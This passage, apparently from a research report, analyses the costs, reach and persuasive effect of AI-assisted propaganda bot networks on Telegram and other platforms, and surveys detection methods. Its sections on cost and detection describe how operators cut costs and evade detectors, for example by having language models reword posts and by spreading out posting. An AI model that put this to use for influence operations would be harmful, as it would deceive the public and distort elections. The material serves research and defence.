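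The explanation fits Telegram's comment sections less well. Telegram lets users hide their phone numbers from strangers, so most readers of a comment can't see a country code. The operators of the Moldovan network also don't seem to have kept a separate set of local accounts, since three-quarters of the accounts also commented in Russian and Ukrainian channels. In The Jerusalem Post, Roozenbeek suggested that prices may also be high because messaging apps check new accounts more strictly than X does. Strict checks could explain why Telegram accounts cost more all year round, but not why prices would rise before elections, unless the apps also tightened the checks then.

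A 12% rise adds only 11 cents to the price of a Telegram account, so it does more to warn researchers than to deter operators. Differences between countries matter more. Averaged over all platforms, a code cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. Vendors stopped selling codes for Russian numbers in September 2025, after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, but kept selling codes for numbers from other countries.

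The listed price can also understate the cost of a working account. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, only 21% of attempts succeeded with one large provider, against more than 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Many platforms now block virtual numbers but find it much harder to tell a physical SIM card in a vendor's rack from an ordinary customer's.

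Fake comments were already cheap before operators had good language models. A 2022 study co-written by Anton Dek, one of the Cambridge researchers, found that about ten euros bought 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical post. That is 5 cents per comment, including the use of the account. Comments at that price were probably short and generic, though. AI has made it cheap to produce comments that respond to a particular post and make a political argument, which used to require a writer.

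### What the Moldovan comments would have cost

OpenMinds counted 62,229 comments from 462 accounts over eleven weeks in 2025, in a study the Kyiv Post reprinted. Musser's figures and the Cambridge prices give a rough estimate of the cost.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, at Musser's lowest rate | 62,229 × $0.06 | about $3,700 |
| Handwritten, at his average rate | 62,229 × $0.44 | about $27,000 |
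| AI drafts checked by a person | 62,229 × $0.20 | about $12,000 |
| AI comments that nobody checks, at 2023 prices | 62,229 × $0.0006 to $0.0024 | $40 to $150 |
| Telegram accounts | 462 × $0.89 | about $410 |

At Cyber Front Z's rates, writers would have cost about $4,400 to $6,900, so doing the work by hand would probably have cost nearer the bottom of the range than the top.

Each account posted about 135 comments. At Musser's average rate for human writers, those comments would have cost $59, so the 89-cent price of an account would hardly have mattered. AI comments that nobody checks would cost between 8 and 32 cents per account. The text now costs less than the account, so an operator has more reason to buy fewer accounts and post more from each.

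This result depends on short prompts. Musser counted only the 40 tokens of the finished comment, but the Moldovan comments responded to posts and earlier comments, so the software must have sent the model that material too. If each prompt was 500 tokens long and cost as much per token as the output, the campaign would have cost about $2,000 at GPT-4's 2023 price, nearly five times as much as the accounts. With GPT-3.5, which was 30 times cheaper than GPT-4 that year, it would have cost about $70. The lower figure is more likely because the network was active in 2025, when cheap models were better and easier to find.

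The accounts probably cost more than $410, because the operators had to replace those that Telegram removed. The Odessa Journal reported a later count of 584 accounts, which brings the cost to about $520. Telegram was especially likely to remove accounts that posted links. Of the first 462 accounts, 118 were for spreading an AI-generated video attacking Sandu, and Telegram removed batches of accounts that had posted the link to it. Replacing all 118 once would have cost about $105.

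Staff would have cost more than the text and the accounts combined. One full-time employee at the highest wage in Musser's range would have earned about $4,200 over the eleven weeks, and a good programmer would probably have cost more. Someone had to choose the channels and themes and deal with faults, such as the account that left 2,815 comments under one post.

The cost of the software is unknown, but Musser's figures can be used to estimate how much an operator could have spent on it without losing money. Compared with paying the average rate for handwritten comments, the software would have paid for itself in this campaign alone if it cost less than about $27,000. At the lowest rate, the limit is about $3,600. The operator probably didn't have to recover the whole cost in Moldova, since most of the accounts were also active in Russian and Ukrainian channels.

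An operator would waste money by training a new language model instead of adapting an existing one. Musser estimated that a propagandist would have to publish about 410 million posts to justify spending $4.6 million on training, whereas adapting an open-weight model cost about $600.

### People who still get paid

The network of paid activists in the same Moldovan election posted mainly on TikTok and Facebook. Măriuța Nistor, a journalist who joined it under a false name for Ziarul de Gardă's *Kremlin’s Digital Army (II)*, recorded the pay rates.

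Managers set a plan of about 100 posts a month. Publishing at least 81 earned 3,000 Moldovan lei, somewhat under $200, and publishing 61 to 80 earned 2,800 lei. The lowest payment was 600 lei, for 30 to 40% of the plan. Full pay comes to about $2 per post. Nistor received $70 in cryptocurrency for 26 posts approved in June 2025, or $2.70 each. Both rates are several times Musser's average for a handwritten post.

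However, the network was paying for more than text. Posts, which could be TikTok videos, appeared on the accounts of people living in Moldova. Managers asked members to collect 1,000 to 1,500 Facebook friends each before the election and to add "personal" posts that made their accounts look authentic. These posts needed a political or social angle, so a recipe didn't count. AI can write such posts but can't supply the Facebook friends.

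The network also used AI for writing. Ana, an undercover BBC reporter, joined 34 other recruits in the network's online training, where they learned to create posts with ChatGPT, according to UNN's *Russian fake news network wants to influence elections in Moldova*. The recruits were paid to choose and adapt the text and post it from their accounts every day.

People's accounts are less useful to an operator on Telegram, because having friends and followers doesn't make a comment more prominent there. That may be why software did the commenting on Telegram while people posted on Facebook and TikTok. The published evidence doesn't show that one operator planned both.

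Finding and managing these people was also expensive. One manager said the organisers had telephoned 12,000 activists and 10,000 sympathisers, trained the best of them and ended up with just over 200 members. At the full rate, 200 members would have cost 600,000 lei a month, or a little under $40,000. Many earned less, but the organisers also had to pay managers and the staff who checked the posts.

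Payments caused trouble too. According to Adnkronos' *Moldova, BBC discovers network offering money in exchange for posts* (2025), most of the money went through Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank linked to the defence ministry. The network offered transfers from Western Europe and cryptocurrency to people who couldn't use the bank. Some members repeatedly submitted the same old post to earn more. In August 2025 someone announced in the group chat that the project was ending for lack of money, then deleted the message within seconds. Members complained about their missing July pay, one wrote "Honestly, I no longer feel like working", and the managers stopped issuing tasks for ten days in the month before the vote. Using software instead of paid members would have avoided all of this, and at least two newsrooms could not have got their reporters hired.

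In return, the network got 55.4 million views on 28,708 posts, which DFRLab attributed to 253 accounts. At $2 per post, the posts would have cost about $57,000, or roughly a dollar per thousand views. This is a rough estimate that assumes every post earned the full rate and leaves out the managers' pay. There may also have been far fewer viewers than views, because many people may have watched several of the videos. Much of the audience came from TikTok recommending the videos to strangers, which Telegram doesn't do for comments.

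### What larger budgets pay for

At its height during the 2016 American election campaign, the Internet Research Agency, whose wages Musser used, had a team of 400 that published almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is about two and a half items per person per week, while even Musser's slowest writers produced five posts an hour. The count probably misses much of what the staff wrote, but the gap suggests that writing took up only part of their time. They also ran 470 pages, accounts and groups, and had to build a following for each.

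The $600,000 that Rybar asked for in its Africa proposal would also have paid mainly for things other than writing, such as local agents and large events, which a language model can't replace. At Musser's average rate, that sum would buy about 1.4 million human-written comments, far more than the Moldovan network posted.

The ChatGPT user who worked on the proposal also generated six posts from one prompt, which appeared on six X accounts. The most successful post had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than who or what had written the text. The sample is small, but the same user, model and prompt produced all six posts, so differences in how the text was made can't explain the result.

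Some operators buy existing accounts or pages. In another Russian-linked operation, targeting Africa, OpenAI found a Facebook page called "Kenya Watchtower" that had started out as "Farmtown5", and it inferred that the operators had got the page from a supplier with no connection to their politics. A page with a history may look more trustworthy than a new one, but it doesn't guarantee readers. The operation's largest page had only about 3,000 followers.

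The Chinese operation that ran AI models on its own computers still had at least hundreds of employees and thousands of fake accounts, according to OpenAI. In the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the ChatGPT user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 accounts within days. Codes for 200 new X accounts would cost about $20 at the Cambridge prices, but those accounts would have no followers.

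Doppelgänger, a similar operation, imitates the websites of real news organisations. For *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (2026), Lyndell obtained hacked correspondence between the Russian presidential administration and the Social Design Agency, the contractor that ran Doppelgänger. Hundreds of people worked on the campaign, including foreign ministry staff who wrote fake reports in several languages and designers who made deepfakes. Political strategists also used AI in planning, to identify the most sensitive issues in each country. Lyndell judged that the team had failed more often than it had succeeded.

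dekoder's *„Nuklearpsychose erzeugen“* (2026), a German summary of the files, adds that the organisers recruited former diplomats, and students and graduates of MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains Russia's diplomats. These are expensive people to employ if their main task is to write fluent German or French, which a language model now does for almost nothing. They may have been more valuable for knowing which rumour would upset German workers or French voters. One proposal in the files was for a network of Telegram channels that would carry genuine Ukrainian news, win readers' trust and then slip in Russian propaganda. dekoder found it unclear whether anyone had built the network. Such channels would need months of reliable news before they could serve their purpose, and AI could reduce the cost of writing that news but couldn't make people subscribe.

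According to Texty's summary, *Як працює російська мережа фейків Doppelgänger для дискредитації України* (2026), the agency also bought advertising from Meta to bring people to its fake websites and staged videos with actors. Some of the videos were filmed in Russia with props that made the setting look like Germany, Italy or Britain. Video generators could probably replace many of those sets today, and Operation Overload already uses such tools to make some of its material. The published examples from the files are mostly from 2022 to 2024, so the agency may need fewer designers and actors now.

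The nonprofit Alliance4Europe reports the largest sum in any of these cases, $39 million, which Moldovan authorities estimated went into the bank accounts of thousands of people around the 2024 presidential election and the referendum on joining the EU. The organisers allegedly paid people to vote against EU membership and to join protests, and used Telegram bots to explain how to open an account. Paying people to write the 62,229 comments would have cost less than a thousandth of that sum, so an operator with such a budget gains little from saving on writers.

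Smaller businesses have more to gain. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the detection company Alethea, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI was lowering the cost of entry enough for "a lot more firms" to offer such services. Musser likewise expected private propaganda firms to have a strong reason to adopt AI, because they keep whatever they save, while a government department whose budget depends on how many people it employs may have a reason not to. He also suspected that many propagandists would choose the easiest tool to use, even when another was cheaper.

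### A news site before and after AI

All of these estimates compare different operations. The website DC Weekly is a rare case in which one operation can be studied before and after it adopted AI. It posed as an American news outlet but was part of a Russian campaign. Its founder, John Mark Dougan, was a former US marine and sheriff's deputy who had fled to Russia. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected the site's articles before the campaign became public and analysed the 22,889 published between April and November 2023.

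Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles word for word, largely from RT and the hard-right American site The Gateway Pundit, and often changed only the name of the source. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere on the same day. One of the first new articles ended with a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others included the model's notes about its instructions, such as an explanation that the text favoured Republicans and showed Democrats in a negative light. The operators also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to rewrite.

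After switching to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during a busier period earlier in the year. Wack and colleagues used that period for comparison because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, which would have made the increase look larger.

The site's sources and subjects changed too. It began using Fox News and Russian state media, whose articles the model could translate and rewrite with the desired slant. Articles about guns and crime became more common, even after the researchers allowed for the extra coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. Their measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but it reflects the mix of topics within a typical article, which can stay the same even if the site covers many more subjects. The change in sources and subjects is better evidence that the site broadened its coverage.

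The researchers then tested whether the faster production made the articles less convincing. They randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed American adults articles from one period or the other. The analysis included 880 participants. Readers became more likely to agree with an article's main claim whichever period it came from. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance. Readers found the website equally credible in both periods.

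Wack and colleagues couldn't determine how much money AI saved because they had no information on the operators' costs. They also couldn't rule out that something else, such as the number of staff, changed at the same time. DC Weekly had few writers to replace, since it had been copying articles, which is even cheaper than having a model rewrite them. AI gave the operators text that a search engine wouldn't expose as stolen, and let them take a story from any source and give it their own slant.

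Dougan appears to have cost very little. Lyndell (2026), in *Johnny on the spot*, drew on an archive of his hacked messages and concluded that he received virtually no money for his work. In 2022 he needed to show savings of 165,000 roubles to get a Russian residence permit, and a friend had to send him 70,000 of that. That May, a Russian military intelligence officer asked him to share links to two Telegram channels, one with fewer than 1,000 subscribers, and he did so immediately. Someone who believes in the cause, or depends on the host country for a residence permit, may distribute propaganda for free.

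DC Weekly existed to spread more than a dozen made-up stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, which Wack and colleagues describe as "carefully crafted". Most of what it published was there only to make it look like a real newspaper. AI made these thousands of ordinary articles cheaper to produce, but somebody still had to invent stories that people would want to repeat.

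## Does the material reach people or change their minds?

A post's reach seems to depend more on which account publishes it than on whether AI wrote it. In survey experiments, AI-written propaganda changes opinions almost as much as propaganda written by people, but surveys only loosely resemble Telegram comment sections. Fake comments may also mislead readers about what other people think, an effect that is harder to measure and may matter more.

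### Six posts from one prompt

The six X posts that Rybar's ChatGPT user generated with one prompt received between 57 and more than 150,000 views. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the accounts' follower numbers. A large account's followers will see whatever it posts, but a small account depends on other people sharing its posts. Follower numbers should matter even more on Telegram, which has no home feed.

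Six posts are too few to establish much more than that. OpenAI gives figures only for the top and bottom posts, so readers can't check whether views of the other four also followed account size. The wording differed, and the accounts may have posted at different times. Follower numbers don't explain the whole gap, since the big account got about 25 views per 100 followers and the small one about 7. Because all six posts were AI-generated, the comparison shows only that AI text doesn't attract readers on its own, not whether a human writer would have done better from the same accounts.

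### A video with more links than views

A group of 118 Moldovan bots posted 3,639 comments linking to an AI-generated video attacking President Sandu, often telling readers that every citizen had to see it. The analysis in the Kyiv Post put the video's views at about 1,400 by 16 September 2025, less than half the number of comments. The Odessa Journal reported 2,900 views as of 30 September, two days after the election.

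The comments may still have brought in some viewers. The channel's few other clips, also AI-generated, had only a few dozen views each, so the links could account for most of the video's audience. People could also read the accusations in the comments without opening the link, and nobody knows how many did.

### What a Telegram view count measures

Telegram shows a view count on every channel post. Two of its own pages, Telegram's *Views and read metrics*, written for app developers, and Telegram's *Channels FAQ*, explain how the count works:

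1. When the bottom edge of a new post appears on someone's screen, the app adds the post to a list.
2. Within five seconds the app sends the list to Telegram, which raises the count of each post on it.
3. Telegram remembers for about four days that this person has seen the post. Anyone who returns to it later counts again.
4. Views of forwarded copies count towards the original post's total.

Someone who scrolls past a short post adds as much to its view count as someone who reads it carefully. Apps also measure how long posts stay on the screen, but they report that separately.

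Forwarding makes it easy to overstate a network's reach. If ten channels forward the same post, adding up their view counts can count the same views many times. *Junk News Distribution on Telegram* (2020), a University of Oxford memo, excluded forwarded messages from its calculations for this reason. The figure of 109 billion views for Russia's fifteen largest channels in 2023 may be too high if it includes posts they forwarded from one another.

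Operators can also buy views and subscribers. In an account republished by Euromaidan Press (2020), a writer for three anonymous Ukrainian channels said the organisers paid for bots to raise the channels' subscriber and view counts, then advertised the channels in popular ones. The prices can be very low. In a test on sponsored posts, NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia, bought 206,234 views, 200 likes and 17,442 fake comments for €252. The test covered Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube, so Telegram's prices may differ.

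Bought subscribers may help attract real ones. *What a Growing Telegram Disinformation Network Reveals About the DSA* (Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón, 2026) describes nineteen channels in nineteen languages with names that roughly mean "common sense". In 2025 each channel passed 10,000 subscribers almost overnight, which suggests that someone had bought accounts. The network had more than 220,000 subscribers at its peak the following winter and fewer than 100,000 by late July 2026. Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón argue that the numbers work as social proof, because a German who comes across a busy channel with 40,000 subscribers will probably assume it is serious. They don't measure how many real readers the network gained this way.

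Comparing a channel's views with its subscriber count can show that the count is inflated. TV6, a Moldovan outlet affiliated with Ilan Shor, had 11,000 subscribers on Telegram, but one of its posts got 14 views. The post was a sarcastic poem that called Moldova a "Republic of Bots" and accused the governing party of faking its support.

Comments have no view counter. Readers see them only if they tap a button under the post or belong to the discussion group where the comments also appear, so the post's view count gives little idea of how many people saw them. OpenMinds counted reactions, the emoji that users can attach to a message. The Moldovan bots' 62,229 comments received more than 14,000, less than one for every four comments, and other bots may have left some of those reactions.

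### Channels with real audiences

Some pro-Kremlin channels have many readers. The Insider's *Talking points from Moscow*, an investigation with Novaya Gazeta Europe, found about 330 channels spreading pro-Kremlin disinformation to German speakers. These channels had 49% of the audience for German news and politics channels. The largest openly pro-Russian one, Neues aus Russland, had 171,000 subscribers and averaged 28,000 views per post.

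According to the investigation, material moved from Russian sources to ordinary German readers through three groups of channels. About fifty channels posted it openly, often quoting Russian propagandists. Another 39 hid their Russian origins and presented it as independent analysis. At least 240 German channels on general subjects, many run by far-right activists and conspiracy theorists, then mixed it with news about elections, migration and health. This last group had about five times the reach of the first two combined and cited or reposted pro-Russian content at least 44,000 times in a year.

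The Insider attributed the open channels' growth to the 2022 invasion, promotion by Russian state media figures and the channels' reposts of one another. It did not list AI as a cause. It also judged the whole group "entirely marginal" in the wider German media, because most Germans don't get their news from Telegram. Der Spiegel, for example, has millions of readers but only 12,000 Telegram subscribers.

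### What the 1.39 billion views include

The largest figure for reach comes from *Beyond the Battlefield* (2026), a joint study by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) and Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation (CCD). Between January 2025 and May 2026, the CCD found 244,000 publications about Ukraine's accession to the EU, with 1.39 billion views. It found that 2,660 of their sources showed signs of inauthentic behaviour, such as synchronised posting.

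The total of 1.39 billion views covers everything the centre collected on the subject, or about 5,700 views per publication. It combines Telegram with other social networks and websites, which count views in different ways. The study doesn't report how many of the views belonged to the 2,660 suspicious sources, so the total is not the audience of fake accounts, let alone of AI-written posts. According to the study's notes, the data are a selective sample that doesn't represent all such activity.

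According to the same document, Ukrainian support for EU membership is still high, which is probably why Russia is aiming more of its effort at audiences in the EU. Support might have been higher without the campaign, but the figures show that a campaign can get a huge number of views without an obvious change in opinion.

### How OpenAI rated the operations

On the six-level Breakout Scale, OpenAI rated five operations that had used its models as follows:

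| Operation | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar, 2024 | 1 | Comments stayed in a few Telegram channels |
| International Burke Institute, 2026 | Low end of 3 | Several platforms, with some signs of reaching real people |
| Fish Food, the Rybar accounts, 2026 | Top end of 3 | Wide spread on X and Telegram |
| No Bell, 2026 | Low end of 4 | African news sites published its articles |
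| Trolling Stone, 2026 | Low end of 4 | Argentine regional news sites published its articles |

No Bell, the Russian-linked operation behind the "Kenya Watchtower" Facebook page, praised Russia and criticised the West to African readers. Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested in Argentina as the alleged leader of a cult. The two operations got the highest ratings despite having few followers on social media. Trolling Stone's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred. No Bell did better by placing articles with news sites, many of them under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", an academic who apparently doesn't exist.

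OpenAI found that the Burke Institute's operators had far more subscribers on Telegram, but that their typical social media posts got few views. Fish Food's rating reflects the audiences of established accounts, including Rybar's main channel. OpenAI saw no mainstream news outlets repeating Fish Food's content.

A high rating means that material appeared in new places, not that many people read it. OpenAI also has an interest in concluding that its products did little harm, although anyone can check most of the follower counts and articles it cites.

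### Does AI-written propaganda persuade people?

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns that researchers had linked to Russia or Iran. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write new articles with the same main claims, and surveyed 8,221 Americans. Among people who had not read an article on a subject, 24.4% agreed with its main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read the GPT-3 version.

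The study of DC Weekly, the fake American news site, likewise found that the site's AI-rewritten articles were about as persuasive as the copied ones. Both studies suggest that operators can switch to AI without losing much persuasive power, though not that AI gives them a large advantage.

Newer models may be more persuasive in conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain. Talking to a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a single message of about 200 words. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

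Most comment bots don't use this advantage. The ones DFRLab and OpenMinds studied in occupied Ukraine seldom replied to anyone, and even a reply under someone's message is very different from a conversation that person has agreed to have.

Each text should be less persuasive in a comment section than in these surveys. Survey participants are paid to read a whole article, while the average bot comment in occupied Ukraine was 120 characters long, and readers had the rest of the page to look at too. Participants also answer questions straight after reading, and many have no firm views on the subject, whereas people living through the war in Ukraine usually do.

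Other differences could make comments more persuasive on Telegram than in a survey. Telegram users may see the same accusation for months from people who appear to be neighbours, and a survey in which participants read one text from a stranger can't measure the effect of such exposure.

The closest evidence from ordinary social media use concerns the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll factory", and predates generative AI. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users before and after the 2016 election and checked which of the agency's posts had appeared in their feeds. One percent of the users, mostly strong Republicans, accounted for 70% of the exposures. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting. The study could have missed a small effect, and wartime Telegram is a very different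 setting.

### Do fake comments create a false majority?

Fake comments would silence people who disagree only if those people mistook them for local opinion and decided that speaking up wasn't worth it. Bots wrote five of the six comments under one post in a channel for the occupied city of Enerhodar, so someone who disagreed would have seen an apparent majority of five to one. DFRLab and OpenMinds thought the bots avoided discussions so as not to provoke contradictory replies.

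*The disconcerting potential of online disinformation* (Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle, 2021) reports an experiment in which some of 2,353 participants saw fake pro-Russian comments. The comments changed opinions and made people less certain of their views. Warning people in advance helped only if the warning refuted the specific arguments in the comments, and that protection was gone two weeks later. *Forged Examples as Disinformation* (Zerback and Töpfl, 2022) found that such comments also distorted people's impressions of public opinion.

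Real users also follow fake signs of approval outside the laboratory. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly gave some of 101,281 comments on a news discussion site a single fake vote. Comments that started with a positive vote ended up with 25% higher ratings on average. Users largely corrected the fake negative votes. The experiment involved votes on everyday discussions, so it doesn't show that people would follow political comments in the same way.

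Evidence that people keep quiet when they feel outnumbered is weaker. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) combined 66 survey studies with more than 27,000 participants. People who thought others agreed with them were more willing to express political opinions, but the correlation was only 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The direction of cause is also unclear, since people who talk more about politics may notice more agreement.

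Criticising the authorities in occupied Ukraine can be dangerous, so residents already have a strong reason to keep quiet, and bots may add little to it. Bots could still affect readers elsewhere, because people who can't visit a town may treat its comment sections as evidence of what residents want. DFRLab and OpenMinds warn that an artificial consensus could help justify Russian control as Russia and Ukraine discuss peace.

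### Do users and owners recognise the bots?

Bots can silence people without persuading them. In September 2025 the administrators of @moldovalibera, a politically neutral Moldovan channel, warned readers that Kremlin bots were active in its chat and asked them not to reply, because replies created "the illusion of an oppositional dialogue". They then deleted all the previous comments, including those written by real readers.

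DFRLab found that the bot accounts it studied were most active where readers already held pro-Russian views. One phrase it tracked in late 2024, which accused Zelensky of caring only about his own finances, appeared 34 times, almost always in pro-Russian channels. The only copy in a Ukrainian channel, that of the news agency UNIAN, had been deleted, so Ukrainian readers saw little of the phrase. In Moldova, too, most bot comments appeared in channels that openly criticised Sandu. Bots in such channels may encourage people who already agree, but they reach few people they could persuade or silence.

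DFRLab found that authentic Telegram users reacted and replied to many of the bots' copied comments. It didn't count how many agreed, argued or told the bot to go away, so the responses don't show whether the comments changed anyone's mind. In Argentina, one user replied "eh????" when a Trolling Stone account commented about Rudnev under a magazine's Instagram post about a musician.

Knowing about bots can itself do harm. Once readers expect bots, politicians can dismiss their opponents' real supporters as fake, as in the "Republic of Bots" poem. Even an operation that nobody believes may make people trust genuine comments less.

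### What would settle the question?

The main reasons for concern are small channels and repetition. A few bots can outnumber the real commenters under a local post, and readers of a local channel may see such comments every day for a year. Fake comments have shifted opinions in experiments, and their effects on Telegram could be real but too gradual for existing studies to detect. If each comment costs a fraction of a cent, even a tiny effect might be worth the money.

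Doubters can point out that most of the measured audiences are small or already sympathetic, and that effects have been found only among people who were asked to read the text. The one study of ordinary social media users found no clear effect. Sandu's party won just over half the vote in Moldova and kept its majority, although nobody can know how it would have done without the bots.

An experiment in real channels could test these views against each other without anyone writing new propaganda. Researchers could work with the owners of several dozen channels to delete bot comments within minutes from a random half of posts, then compare how many real users commented on each half and how many disagreed with the bots' line. To measure how the bots affect people's sense of what the majority believes, they would have to remove all bot comments from some channels for several weeks and leave other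 channels as they were. They could then ask subscribers in both groups what they believed and what they thought most local people believed.

Existing data on Telegram's removals allow a rougher test. DFRLab and OpenMinds saw 124 bot accounts stop posting on 3 September 2024, and 159 new ones become active on 5 and 6 September. If the bots had been discouraging dissent, real users in the affected channels should have disagreed more openly during that gap and less once the new accounts arrived. Two days is a short time for people to regain their confidence, though, so finding no change would be weaker evidence against the effect than finding a change would be for it.

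## How are coordinated and AI-written accounts detected on Telegram?

Investigators look at an account's profile and activity, the wording of its comments, and its connections with other accounts or channels. Language models have most weakened the methods that search for copied text or bad grammar, and have had less effect on those that compare what accounts argue and how they reply to other people. Several detectors score well in published tests, but mostly on careless networks, because those are the ones researchers find.

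### Profiles and activity

Telegram labels the bots it permits, so researchers can count them easily. In *TeraGram* (2026), a large dataset of Telegram messages, they make up 0.4% of users and 0.14% of messages. The dataset doesn't measure covert comment bots, which are unlabeled and harder to find.

A user's profile offers few clues. A channel's moderators can see a name, often a nickname, and whether the person is online. Users can also show a photo, a phone number and a username, but many hide them, as Kireev and colleagues point out in their study of 13 channels in 2023. After Telegram deletes an account, often only the comments remain.

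The number of comments an account posts is a better clue. In the channels for occupied Ukraine that DFRLab and OpenMinds studied, the bots posted an average of 84 comments a day. Kireev and colleagues found that more than 70% of ordinary users wrote fewer than ten messages in two months, while propaganda accounts often wrote more than that in a day. The propaganda accounts also commented in several channels at once, whereas most users commented in only one. More than half of the propaganda accounts were active for less than a day.

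Operators can avoid attention by posting less from each account, as most of the bots that survived in occupied Ukraine did, but they then have to buy more accounts. If the Moldovan network had posted only ten comments per account, it would have needed about 6,200 accounts for its 62,229 comments. At 89 cents each, those would have cost around $5,500 instead of $410.

Account names can help identify bots, but they are easy to change. Most bots in occupied Ukraine had usernames made of random Latin letters, and few had photos. Some paired a woman's photo with a man's name. The account "kewalian" used the name "Maria Gorbunova" in December 2024 and "Xaro. T" by May 2025. Kireev and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether usernames referred to anything in Russian or English, and it found a reference in 84.7% of ordinary users' names but only 20.3% of propaganda accounts' names. However, 65 of the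 accounts they captured live had names like John_Smith31, a pattern that disappeared on 18 September 2023. A language model can generate thousands of plausible names, but a simple script with a list of surnames could already do that years ago.

Posting at all hours used to be a fairly reliable sign of a bot. DFRLab and OpenMinds found that the bots they studied posted at the same times as real users, probably because the operators had scheduled comments for the daytime. But the bots' comments were longer than real users', averaging 120 characters. Real users often answer with one word or an emoji, which the accounts in the 2023 study never did. An operator can remove this difference by asking the model for shorter comments.

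### Did a machine write the text?

Mistakes in the text still expose some accounts. OpenAI named a network after its bad grammar in 2024, and DFRLab and OpenMinds inferred the use of AI from comments that were grammatical but absurd. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of detection methods, therefore goes a little too far in claiming that language models have made detection by grammar mistakes or simple repetition "obsolete". But these mistakes expose only operators who don't check their output, and better models make fewer of them.

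Software can also look for statistical patterns in machine-written text. In *TeleTwin*, their simulation of Telegram channels, Despoina Antonakaki and Sotiris Ioannidis trained a program to distinguish a language model's posts from real posts by the channels the model was imitating. Given one random post of each kind, the program would rank the machine-written one as more suspicious 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

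An investigator would do worse in practice, because the program learned from known examples written by one model, Qwen2.5-72B, and an operator can choose another. Comments are also shorter than most channel posts, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis note that AI-text detectors have limited reliability on short social media texts in several languages.

Correctly identifying whether a text is AI-written doesn't show whether the account is fake. A real person may use AI to translate or edit a comment, and the paid activists in Moldova could have written their posts themselves. AI-written text is useful evidence only when something else already connects the accounts.

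The survey also describes StyloCPA, a system that looks for sudden changes in an account's writing, which may mean that its owner has sold or automated it. This works best on platforms where each user has a public timeline. On Telegram, an investigator would have to collect the person's comments from many channels, and an account that lasts less than a day has almost no earlier writing to compare.

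### Accounts and channels that act together

Shared wording was the strongest sign of coordination in the 2023 study. Kireev and colleagues linked two accounts if both had posted the same text of more than ten characters. In the hand-labelled sample, propaganda accounts had an average of 11.7 links each, and ordinary users had 0.18. Almost 93% of the ordinary users had none. Among the rest, the most commonly shared text was the notice that Russian law requires "foreign agents" to attach to their posts.

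Language models largely defeat this method because they can reword one message in hundreds of ways. Investigators can instead compare meanings with an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. DFRLab and OpenMinds sorted the comments they studied into themes this way. But people who support the same party also make the same arguments, so a shared theme is weaker evidence of coordination than a shared paragraph.

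Timing can be strong evidence when posts match to the second, as in the thirty-nine Moldovan channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis's *Coordinated Information Dissemination on Telegram and Reddit During Political Turbulence* (2026) provides a baseline for ordinary news channels. Among international outlets covering Venezuela, nearly identical posts at nearly the same time were rare, and most of them followed breaking news. Speed alone is weaker evidence, since one forward in ten in the real channels behind *TeleTwin* came within about two minutes of the original post. Operators can also avoid matching times by having software spread the posts over several hours, with or without AI.

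Forwards are harder to disguise because each copy shows its source. DFRLab used them to map the Info Defense network. An operator can now avoid being traced this way by having a language model reword a post for each channel, which may have happened between the Moldovan channels that Colun followed. However, the reworded posts lose the link that leads readers back to the original channel.

### How the EPFL detector works

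Kireev and colleagues, two of whom worked at the Swiss university EPFL, designed a detector that a channel's moderators could run themselves. Their first version appeared in June 2024. The detector compares a reply with the message it answers. It doesn't use names or photos, which operators can change, or an account's contacts, which Telegram doesn't show to moderators.

The propaganda accounts of 2023 pasted prepared texts under messages on roughly the right subject. Their replies lacked the small words that people use to connect an answer to what someone has just written, such as "I agree" or "but". The detector uses this mismatch in three steps:

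1. It takes the user's message and the reply to it.
2. An embedding model trained on Russian turns each text into a list of numbers.
3. A small neural network receives both lists together and classifies the reply as propaganda or ordinary.

The operator controls the reply but not the message that prompted it, so changing the reply's style may not be enough to escape.

The researchers trained the detector on messages from 16 August to 18 September 2023 and tested it on messages from the following four weeks. Half of the test messages were propaganda. They compared the detector with four other methods. One used simple features such as message length, punctuation, links and reply speed, one used only the user's message, one used only the reply, and one added up the results of the last two. They also tested all five on subjects that had not appeared in training and on a second network.

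| Method | All subjects | New subjects | Pro-Ukrainian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple features | 83.8% | 88.6% | 80.6% |
| User's message only | 79.0% | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| Reply only | 96.8% | 89.4% | 81.2% |
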